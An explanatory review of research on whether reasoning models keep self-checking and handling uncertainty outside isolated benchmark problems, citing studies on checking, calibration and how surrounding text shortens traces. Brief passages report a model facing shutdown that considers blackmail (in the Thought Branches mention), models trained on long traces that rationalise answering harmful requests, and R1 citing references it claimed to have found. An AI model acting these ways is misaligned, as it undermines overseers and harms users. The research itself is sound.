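# Whether reasoning models keep checking their work and managing uncertainty outside isolated test problems

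## Reasoning traces, self-checking and changes of setting

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Researchers measure a trace's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a trace for an olympiad problem can run to more than 20,000 of them. The model writes both the trace and the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. The trace can therefore help the model reach an answer, because once the model has written "7 × 12 = 84", it can use the 84 in the next step.

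Besides working toward an answer, models redo sums in their reasoning traces, try a second method, write "wait" or "maybe", and drop an approach halfway through. Self-verification means checking a result the model has already reached, by recomputing, testing or using a second method. Uncertainty management means voicing doubt, weighing alternatives, or deciding whether to go on, ask or abstain. Most of the evidence for both habits comes from isolated problems, which are self-contained and stand alone in one prompt, as in most benchmarks. In ordinary use, a model is more often given an embedded problem, where the same question appears among other text, earlier turns of a conversation or other tasks.

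### Where the checking came from

The usual account begins in January 2025 with R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company took a base model, which had learned to predict text and little else, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The model attempted a problem, a program scored the attempts, and an update made the high-scoring ones more likely. The program could check the attempts by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running code against test cases.

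For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Attempt *i* earned a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* for a correct answer and for keeping reasoning and answer between the right tags, and the training algorithm turned the reward into an "advantage":

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training raised the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowered it for tokens in the others. Nobody scored the reasoning itself, so an attempt that doubled back three times and got the right answer received the same reward as one that reached it directly. Doubling back could therefore become more frequent if it made right answers more likely.

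It did seem to spread. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers also counted ten reflective words, among them "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" itself was nearly absent early on, turned up occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. (The timing calls for some caution. At about step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and longer attempts have more room for the word.)

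*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why the same reinforcement learning improves some models much more than others. The researchers trained two small base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned bad approaches, while Llama rarely did either. When the researchers showed Llama example traces containing these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen, even if every example ended in a wrong solution. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning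 amplifying only behaviors that already appear in a model's successful attempts.

The claim that nobody wrote these habits in is therefore true of the reward but rather doubtful for the training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports "wait" and "verify the problem" in the output of DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a model still in pre-training, when given its own wrong reasoning followed by "Wait,", could go on to write that it had made a mistake. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trace the word most thoroughly in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that lacked "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers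 published every training stage, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 during mid-training, when the data included reasoning traces, and then to about 12.7 during reinforcement learning. This shows the stage at which the word became common, though not which documents it came from. It is still fairly clear that the word came from the data first and that some training recipes then made it more frequent.

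The developers of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, first trained it on thousands of example traces in a conversational, human-like style. These traces were a further source of its human-sounding habits, so *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of the model's traces, warns against treating those habits as something the model rediscovered by itself.

Checkable problems may also matter because of a weakness in the older training method, in which people rank pairs of responses. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this method tends to suppress backtracking. On any single question, people often prefer a clean, direct solution to one that backtracks needlessly, and a ranking records only which response they preferred, no matter how much backtracking helps over many questions.

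### One trace, sentence by sentence

Suppose we ask a model how many eggs Mara has left after buying 7 dozen and breaking 15. Both the problem and the trace below are invented. The labels are the seven sentence functions that Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) use in *Reasoning Shift*, a study of how surrounding text affects reasoning.

| Sentence in the trace | Function |
|---|---|
| I need the number of unbroken eggs. | Problem setup (restating the task) |
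| I'll find the total first, then take away the broken ones. | Plan generation (deciding what to do) |
| A dozen is 12. | Fact retrieval (recalling without computing) |
| 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 79. | Active computation (working towards the answer) |
| So the answer is 79. | Final answer emission (stating an answer) |
| Wait, I'm not sure about that subtraction. | Uncertainty management |
| 79 + 15 = 94, not 84. | Active computation |
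| 84 − 15 = 69. | Active computation |
| So 84 eggs, less the 15 broken ones, leaves 69. | Result consolidation (pulling results together) |
| The answer is 69. | Final answer emission |

The 79 is the candidate answer, the first complete answer a model reaches, before any checking or revision. Adding the 15 back on is self-verification, which has no label of its own in the table. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses an almost identical list with an eighth entry, "self checking". Without that entry, the doubt is labelled uncertainty management and the sum that tests the answer can't be distinguished from any other sum, so counting the seven functions can miss some of the checking.

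*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) separates verification (only the checking step) from backtracking (the change of course that may follow). The separation is useful because a model can miss an error, or detect it and fail to correct it. The error detection rate is the share of wrong candidate answers that the model's own check detects. The repair rate is the share of detected errors that the model then corrects. If a model reaches 100 wrong candidate answers, detects 40 and corrects 30 of those, its detection rate is 40% and its repair rate is 75%, and it still gives 70 wrong answers.

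Real traces are less tidy than the egg example. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reproduces R1's trace for a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 quickly reached the correct total of 3, then went back three times to check whether "half that much" might mean something else, and got 3 each time. The study's term for this is "rumination".

### Four ways to measure the habits

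The easiest way to measure self-checking is to count words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", but a model can check without using any of them. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen write "8*35 is 280 which is too high"; later it tried one combination after another until one fitted, without comment. Someone counting words would conclude that the model was losing the habit of checking. This is also how researchers can find that Qwen models verify their work in one study and never write "wait" in another.

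Labels from a judge model, a second language model that reads the trace and labels each sentence, reflect the meaning more closely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wrote an early prompt for this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, with labels such as "deduction", "uncertainty-estimation" and "backtracking", and later schemes build on it. In the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label, uncertainty management made up 14.0% of the sentences and active computation 32.7%. But judges make mistakes that may not cancel out. When Kou and colleagues compared judge and human labels of revision, the judge's labels showed the opposite trend to the human ones.

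Researchers can also locate the first candidate answer and treat everything after it as a separate part of the trace. *First Try Matters* (2025) does this to compare the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B stated its first candidate after 797 tokens on average, in traces that averaged 3,421, so most of the text came after that candidate. The first candidate can be hard to locate. The rule in *The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits the trace into chunks and takes the earliest one that contains the *final* answer, so in the egg trace it would skip the 79 and select the chunk with the 69. On multiple-choice questions, a model may also settle on an option without naming its letter.

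The remaining method is to regenerate the end of a trace. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones with different material in the prompt. Because the reasoning before the cut is the same, any difference in the new tokens must come from the prompt or from chance, and chance differences average out over many traces. The new tokens can show whether the model stops or starts another check, but rarely whether that check finds anything.

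### Checks that do nothing

A check can sit in plain view and have almost no bearing on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test for this one step at a time. They cut the trace after a step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they slightly alter the numbers in that step and see how far the probability moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The average size of the two movements is the step's True-Thinking Score:

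TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

To test the checking line in the egg trace, one would corrupt the numbers before it, leave the line unchanged, and see whether it still makes the model more likely to answer 69. If it doesn't, the line is decorative. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and over 30% of the much larger Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification.

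Those percentages probably exaggerate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. Forcing an immediate answer misses any effect a sentence has through the reasoning that follows it. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading towards the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to the correct answer, 19. An answer forced at that sentence does not reflect the correction, but when the researchers let the model continue from there 100 times, accuracy rose sharply. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations. The study covered only ten problems and one mid-sized model, and it gives no reason to count a check as useful if the model then ignores the result.

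Kou and colleagues gave models two copies of a half-finished solution, one with an arithmetic error added, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, these words distinguished incorrect steps from correct ones better than before. They also became more common after both kinds of step, so some of the extra ones were false alarms.

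### Four changes of setting

R1-Zero's training template held one question from one user. A habit learned on such prompts may or may not carry over to others. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the inputs used to train or measure a behaviour and the inputs people give the model in practice.

One such change adds other text around the problem without altering it. Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a maths problem in one condition, and added a second, independent problem to the same message in another. A different change is to present the problem as the next message in a conversation, after the model has answered something unrelated. Neither change makes the problem harder, but the reasoning traces were up to 74% shorter.

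How much a model checks its work can depend on the kind of task. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* that when they rewarded models only for correct answers, backtracking and checking emerged in just one model, in maths but not in coding. When they also rewarded longer reasoning, both behaviours emerged in every model and in both subjects. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, how much R1 re-examined its first answer also varied far more between kinds of task than how long it spent stating the problem. Changing the task also makes reasoning harder to measure. *Thought Branches* (2025) introduced new sentence labels, such as "situation assessment" and "action execution", for traces in which a model faces shutdown and considers blackmail, because categories made for maths did not fit.

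The largest change of setting is from answering questions to acting as an agent. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Its scaffold is the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, and its trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations on one task. For an agent, checking may mean running a test or reopening a file, and a mistake may alter something before the agent checks its work. An agent also tends to face the other changes of setting at the same time, because its context fills up with tool output, earlier attempts and unfinished work. Rodionov and colleagues left agents to future work, so their results may not apply to them.

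For each of these changes, researchers need to find out whether a habit seen on isolated problems persists and, if it does, whether it still works. A model could write "wait" as often as before but catch fewer errors. It could also check less and lose little accuracy, since most checks on isolated problems only confirm the first answer. Word counts and sentence labels can show whether a habit persists, but detection and repair rates are needed to show whether checking still works. For expressed doubt, the test is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, a well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it claims an 80% chance of success.

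## What self-checking contributes on isolated problems

*First Try Matters* measures how much eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, gain from checking their work after their first candidate answer. The researchers used five sets of maths problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the AMC (American school contests), OlympiadBench and MATH-500. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so each model attempted every AIME problem 32 times. Each model attempted every AMC problem four times and every remaining problem once, for a total of 3,427 traces per model.

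### Before and after the first answer

To find the answers in a trace, the researchers gave a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the problem and the trace with its lines numbered. They asked it to list every line that states an answer, or that leaves only a trivial step such as reducing a fraction, and told it not to judge whether the answer was right. In the egg trace from the previous section, this method would list the wrong 79 as well as the 69. Four people reviewed 426 of the listed answers and accepted about 94%. A program then compared each answer with the known solution.

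The researchers call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections only confirmed the answer the model already had, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five problem sets, everything after the first candidate raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. (The average token counts in the paper's appendix work out a little lower, at about 15% to 41%.)

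The 2% figure makes checking look more useless than it is. Most first answers are right, and a check on a right answer has nothing to correct. It is more informative to ask what share of the *wrong* first answers ended up right, and the published accuracies allow an estimate:

net recovery = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100 − first accuracy)

This is a net figure because any right answer that the model spoils counts against it. If the model spoils none, net recovery equals the error detection rate multiplied by the repair rate. For Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, the estimate varies enormously between problem sets:

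| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net recovery | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 2,522 | 2,345 |

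All eight models had their highest net recovery on MATH-500, from 29% to 67%. On the 2024 AIME it stayed below 10% for every model, and one small model trained on R1's traces ended up slightly less accurate than its first answers. So late checks correct a fair share of wrong answers on easy problems and very few on hard ones. A likely reason is that errors on easy problems tend to be slips, which a second pass can catch. On a hard problem the model may lack the right idea, and then it will probably make the same mistake again. Some of the MATH-500 recoveries may not be real, though. Only about 8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers there were wrong, and an extractor that gets roughly 6% of candidates wrong could account for some of those.

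Models also seem to check more on easier problems. Six of the eight stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on either of the harder AIME sets, and Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 on MATH-500 against 3.7 on the 2025 AIME. The researchers conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. The token counts in the table weaken this conclusion a little, because Qwen3-8B wrote more after its first answer on the harder problems. This checking made up a smaller share of the trace because the model took so long to reach that answer.

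The researchers also tested cutting off the late checks. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote, and ended the reasoning at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and traces became 29.9% shorter. They then added a second small model, which used the problem alone to determine whether Qwen3-8B could continue to a third candidate. Compared with uncut reasoning, this version's accuracy was 2.9 points lower and it used 24.5% fewer tokens. Both losses in accuracy are close to what the comparison of first and final answers would predict, which is some reassurance that the comparison measures the right thing.

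The 1.4 to 3.5 points reflect only checks made after the first full answer. A model that redoes a subtraction halfway through a solution is also verifying its work, but *First Try Matters* counts those tokens as part of reaching the first answer. Self-verification as a whole could therefore contribute a good deal more.

### What models learn from traces that check

Late checks rarely change an answer, so it is odd that training on traces full of them makes models better. *First Try Matters* investigates this using correct traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer came up more than six times. The researchers cut each trace at the first candidate answer, closed the reasoning there, and had the original model write its final response. They repeated this for the second through sixth candidates, which gave six training sets, "cut-at-1" to "cut-at-6". Traces with more checking are longer,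 so they trimmed every set to 28 million tokens, which left 6,754 questions in cut-at-1 and 3,405 in cut-at-6.

They then trained two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, cut-at-6 beat cut-at-1 by an average of 4.05 points, even though it had only half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and late checks for only 0.3, although the cut-at-6 traces had an average of 5,636 more tokens of checking. With R1's traces, late checks contributed more, 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

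The models may have learned so little about correction because the training traces contained so little of it. To test this, the researchers built five more training sets from about 6,000 problems, varying the share of problems whose trace showed a wrong answer being corrected from none to all. Changing this share made no real difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time for the trained Llama models and 3.6% to 4.6% for the Qwen models, with no upward trend in either.

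Reinforcement learning also seems to work mainly by improving first answers. In a comparison of two models before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of late checks grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The researchers suggest that a trace with several candidate answers shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which improves its first attempt. The experiment can't separate this hypothesis from simpler explanations, such as the benefit of working through the same problem repeatedly. Either way, the value of checking in the training data differs from its value when the model answers, so a trained model could stop checking its answers and still keep most of what it learned from traces that included checking.

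### Checks that find the mistake

Part of the trouble may be the kind of checking that models do. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 reasoning steps, most of them from R1, into 17 categories. R1 often looked back over its work for errors, but it very rarely worked out why an attempt had failed or changed strategy as a result.

One of the rare examples of fuller self-checking came from R1, on a geometry problem that stated that a quadrilateral inside a triangle had an area of 288. R1 noticed that the coordinates supplied with the diagram gave the entire triangle an area of only 81. It worked out that the coordinates were there just for drawing the figure, stopped relying on them and started over. More often, models restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

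Chen and colleagues also looked at what R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, did after giving an answer. R1 corrected five wrong answers, each time by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. This is less encouraging than the MATH-500 recoveries above, and it adds to the suspicion that some of those were also format fixes.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace just after that answer and added instructions and worked examples for a fuller kind of reflection, in which the model finds the cause of a failure, considers what would have happened otherwise, and adjusts its strategy. The models now corrected 43 of the 62.

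So the models could often solve these problems, but their usual way of checking didn't lead them to the right answers. I'd be careful, though, about treating 43 out of 62 as the share of errors models would fix in ordinary use.

The researchers used the answer key to pick out wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would overturn. A fresh attempt with no special instructions might also have solved some of the 62.

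Newer models show signs of checking more usefully. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the more recent MiniMax-M2, they found that it looked back for errors more often in its correct traces than in its incorrect ones, which had not been true of the earlier models. MiniMax-M2 still rarely tried to identify the cause of an error.

Checking could also help a model more if the model saved it for the answers it is least sure of. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found a way to encourage this while trying to improve calibration. They had a model answer each training question ten times and used the percentage of correct answers as its confidence label, so seven right out of ten gave a label of 70. They then trained the model to state that number after its answer. The training applied only to the tokens of the confidence statement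 and did not reward longer reasoning or checking.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A model that claims 90% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the training cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.21 to 0.06. On MATH-500, which the model had not trained on, its ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.18 and its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained only 1.4 points of accuracy on MATH-500.

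Llama checked its own work in fewer than 1.5% of its GSM8K responses before the training on confidence labels and in 20% afterwards, by GPT-4.1's count. The checking was concentrated in responses with low stated confidence, and the least confident responses were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. Because the model states its confidence last, long and hesitant reasoning may have caused the low confidence. Jang and colleagues therefore also asked for the confidence rating before the reasoning began, and it matched actual accuracy about as well as when it came last. When they trained on random confidence labels instead, accuracy was 2.1 points lower and responses were about 49 tokens shorter, so most of the benefit depended on accurate labels.

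Jang and colleagues also prompted the model to try a different approach when it initially stated low confidence. On the 159 questions where it had stated a confidence of 0 or 10, accuracy rose by about 55 points. Unlike the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this one didn't need an answer key to decide which responses to revisit. But both of Jang's models are small chat models that rarely checked their work beforehand, and the researchers report that some low-confidence responses fell into long, redundant loops. It isn't clear how much a large reasoning model, which already checks its work all the time, would gain.

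### Checking too much and too little

Without such training, whether a model checks its work can depend on the first word of its reasoning. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested this on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on its larger models' output. They fixed the opening of the reasoning trace and let the model continue. The model usually went on to doubt, backtrack and verify if the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", but tended to go straight to an answer if it began with "To". Across four maths benchmarks, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. Openings that led to backtracking generally gave better results on these benchmarks.

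The researchers then compared two kinds of question that call for different approaches. One was addition in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, so habits from ordinary arithmetic can cause mistakes. Asked for 66 + 50, the 8-billion-parameter model began with "First", mishandled the carry and answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, added 48 and 35 to get 83, and converted back to 146. It then repeated the sum in base 7 and again got 146, the correct answer. Openings of this kind improved performance on such sums by up to 60%, but when the researchers didn't choose the opening, the model mostly answered directly.

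The other kind was simple factual questions, such as the capital of Greece. When its response began with "The", the smallest model answered Athens at once. When it began with "Okay", the model named Athens, considered Thessaloniki, went back and forth for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki. The models did better on these questions when they answered directly, but their default was closer to the long, wavering style. Unlike on the sums, where they checked too little, they checked these answers too much.

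The capitals also show why checking can do harm. In base 7 the model has a second method, and agreement between two methods is real evidence. For a capital city it has only its memory, and consulting the same memory again adds nothing new, while each round of doubt is another chance to talk itself into the wrong answer. (This explanation goes a little beyond what the researchers tested.)

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to training data. DeepSeek trained these models on a mixture of direct solutions and backtracking ones, and nothing in a problem shows why its example solution used one style or the other, so the model may pick up on irrelevant cues. To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small models on a puzzle with two branches, only one of which leads to the required number. The example solutions took the right branch without explaining the choice. As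 training went on, the models became very confident in their choice of branch, even when it was wrong, and just reordering the equations in the prompt could change which branch they took.

Repeated attempts also became less useful, because the models kept making the same choice. This decline disappeared when the researchers added a line to each example explaining why its branch was the right one. After 16 passes through the data, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 93% of the puzzles in a single attempt and nearly all of them within 32. The puzzle is far simpler than real reasoning, and the experiments on opening words cover only small models trained by imitation. Larger models may well choose better between the two styles.

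### Carrying the habit to other tasks

Reasoning models often train on contest maths, which differs from base-7 sums and capital cities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether reasoning habits carry over from one subject to another. They trained base models to imitate 20,000 long traces for Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section. The traces are full of trial and error, backtracking and checking, but contain almost no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic.

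The larger Qwen model they trained, Qwen3-14B-Base, improved on much more than the puzzle. Its score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH-500, from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When the researchers instead trained it on real maths problems with tidy solutions and no exploratory reasoning, it reached only 82.4% on MATH-500 and 17.0% on the AIME. The way the traces proceed seems to matter a lot, even when they contain no relevant subject knowledge. These gains can't be attributed to checking alone, since the Countdown traces also teach a model to break problems down and search for solutions.

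The gains in maths did not extend to every model. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters but started out much weaker at maths, and the same puzzle traces raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, though its LiveCodeBench score rose from 17.6% to 22.1%. Qwen3-14B lost about three points on an instruction-following test.

Ren and colleagues also tracked how the habits developed over 640 training steps, this time with 20,000 long traces for maths problems. They counted phrases such as "hold on" and "try again" for backtracking and "double-check" or "test case" for verification. On LiveCodeBench, the trained Qwen3-14B first got much worse:

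| Training step | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Backtracking per 1,000 tokens (correct / incorrect traces) | Verification per 1,000 tokens (correct / incorrect traces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 765 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 14,600 | 2.2 / 0.9 | 10.8 / 1.9 |
| 40 | 37.4% | 22,100 | 18.6 / 17.2 | 10.1 / 5.1 |
| 160 | 48.3% | 15,700 | 11.7 / 10.6 | 11.0 / 4.8 |
| 640 | 55.1% | 12,500 | 8.2 / 10.4 | 6.7 / 4.0 |

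By step 40, the model had started using backtracking phrases and was writing nearly 30 times as much as at the start, but its accuracy had not improved. Accuracy rose later, as its traces became shorter and backtracked less. From step 20 on, verification was more frequent in correct traces, which is consistent with it being helpful. But easier problems may also leave the model more room to verify, and the counts rely on a fixed list of phrases, which is an imperfect method.

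A smaller model can stay stuck in the early phase. After the same training, Qwen3-1.7B's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 9.1% to 7.0%, and it still wrote almost 29,000 tokens per problem. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Counting mentions of checking would have given it a very high rating. On the same problem, the 14-billion-parameter model tested each candidate, confirmed the result by a second method and stopped.

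### Doubt that does not lead to abstention

Managing uncertainty also includes deciding not to answer. The maths and coding benchmarks in these studies barely test this, because every problem has a solution and declining to answer scores no better than guessing. The traces give some idea of how models handle doubt under those conditions. In the Thessaloniki example, the model repeatedly wrote that it was unsure and should look for a reliable source. It had no way to consult one, and its final answer gave the wrong capital without mentioning any doubt.

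Chen and colleagues quote a similar case, in which R1 counted the ways to fill in a Sudoku-like grid. Late in the trace, it introduced a formula from "references" it claimed to have found, accepted it for now, and eventually gave a wrong answer, citing those references and the time already spent. Guesses and half-remembered parallels like these tend to come later in R1's failed traces, where hypotheses appeared 47% of the way through on average, compared with 35% in correct traces. The same pattern appeared in traces for competitive programming problems, though not in those of MiniMax-M2. Late guessing could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable, at least for some models, but it did not stop R1 from giving one.

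Training on long traces can even make a model less likely to decline. Ren and colleagues tested this with harmful requests, which a model should refuse. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base gave a fully harmful response to 20.0% of them. This rose to 23.3% after training on the maths problems with short solutions, and to 53.7% after training on the same problems with long reasoning traces. The model's reasoning often mentioned the danger but then justified answering anyway, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. The researchers suspect that long traces teach a general habit of continuing until something works, and that the model treats refusal as another obstacle to overcome. Refusing a harmful request is different from admitting that a question has no answer, so this is only indirect evidence about the latter. But both require the model to stop looking for a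 way to answer, and long maths traces contain few examples of that.

If placing a problem among other text only removed the checks after the first answer, the models in *First Try Matters* should lose only about 1.4 to 3.5 points on average, and no more than about 3 points on either AIME. A much larger loss would mean that the surrounding text had also damaged the reasoning that leads to the first answer.

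## How surrounding text changes the length and accuracy of reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues published *Reasoning Shift* in April 2026 and later revised it. In the revised version, they gave five reasoning models the 400 olympiad-level maths problems of IMOAnswerBench and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science test. Each model attempted every problem in four conditions.

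In the baseline condition, the prompt contained one problem and a request to reason step by step. In the long-input condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem, between the labels "Old data" and "Old data ends", to make the plays easy to identify as irrelevant. In the multi-turn condition, the problem was the second message of a conversation that began with a different problem. In the two-problem condition, one message contained two independent problems, and the researchers divided the number of reasoning tokens by two to get an average per problem. Every model could reason for up to 80,000 tokens, far more than it usually needed, so the token limit can't explain a shorter trace.

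Each cell below gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Benchmark and model | Alone | Second turn | After Shakespeare | Two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMOAnswerBench** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% / 28,771 | 67.0% / 17,404 | 67.8% / 16,415 | 62.4% / 20,165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% / 9,240 | 71.0% / 7,530 | 67.0% / 6,252 | 52.8% / 5,635 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% / 24,180 | 69.3% / 19,831 | 64.0% / 11,876 | 64.0% / 17,408 |
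| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% / 23,090 | 82.5% / 21,693 | 80.3% / 19,879 | 67.0% / 13,653 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% / 29,615 | 72.8% / 30,421 | 70.8% / 23,380 | 65.0% / 19,630 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% / 12,364 | 83.8% / 4,722 | 82.1% / 6,939 | 83.6% / 7,279 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% / 3,638 | 78.5% / 1,353 | 82.6% / 2,047 | 79.8% / 2,219 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% / 10,762 | 72.5% / 4,476 | 57.6% / 3,711 | 64.0% / 7,466 |
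| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% / 12,927 | 88.7% / 3,334 | 89.6% / 10,922 | 89.4% / 7,918 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% / 11,121 | 73.2% / 4,669 | 78.0% / 7,619 | 70.7% / 7,635 |

The traces were shorter than the baseline in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, whose traces on IMOAnswerBench were about 3% longer in the multi-turn condition. The largest reduction was in Gemini 3 Flash's traces on GPQA-Diamond, which were 74% shorter in the second turn (3,334 tokens instead of 12,927). Its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing tokens had contributed very little. gpt-oss-120b's traces on the same questions were about two thirds shorter after the Shakespeare text, but its accuracy fell much more, from 78.3% to 57.6%.

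Accuracy did not rise in any of the 30 comparisons, though several of the drops are small enough to be chance. (With 400 problems and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of a score is about 2 points.)

The reduction in trace length poorly predicts the loss in accuracy. On IMOAnswerBench, Gemma 4 31B's traces were 32% shorter after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell by 5.7 points. With two problems in the prompt, its traces were 39% shorter, but accuracy fell by 19.9 points. Pairing problems lowered accuracy the most on this benchmark for four of the five models, and for gpt-oss-120b it tied with the Shakespeare text.

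*First Try Matters* estimated that everything after the first candidate answer adds about 1.4 to 3.5 points. Three of the five models lost 2 points or less on IMOAnswerBench in the multi-turn condition, which is about what they would lose if they skipped late checks. The losses after the Shakespeare, from 2.5 to 9.8 points, are mostly larger than the estimate, and the two-problem losses, from 9.8 to 19.9 points, are several times larger. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but losses of 10 or 20 points suggest that the surrounding text also affects the reasoning before the first answer.

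### What shortens a trace

Even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces on MATH-500 by 18%, and longer insertions cut them by half. Reasoning also became gradually shorter as more turns were added to a conversation.

The change might have occurred because Shakespeare is an odd thing to put before a maths problem, so Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with lemmas and proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The results on IMOAnswerBench were almost the same. With the lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% using 11,055 tokens, compared with 64.0% and 11,876 tokens after Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% using 15,465 tokens, compared with 67.8% and 16,415. The researchers did not select lemmas that would help with the problem being solved, so this result does not extend to text that a model needs.

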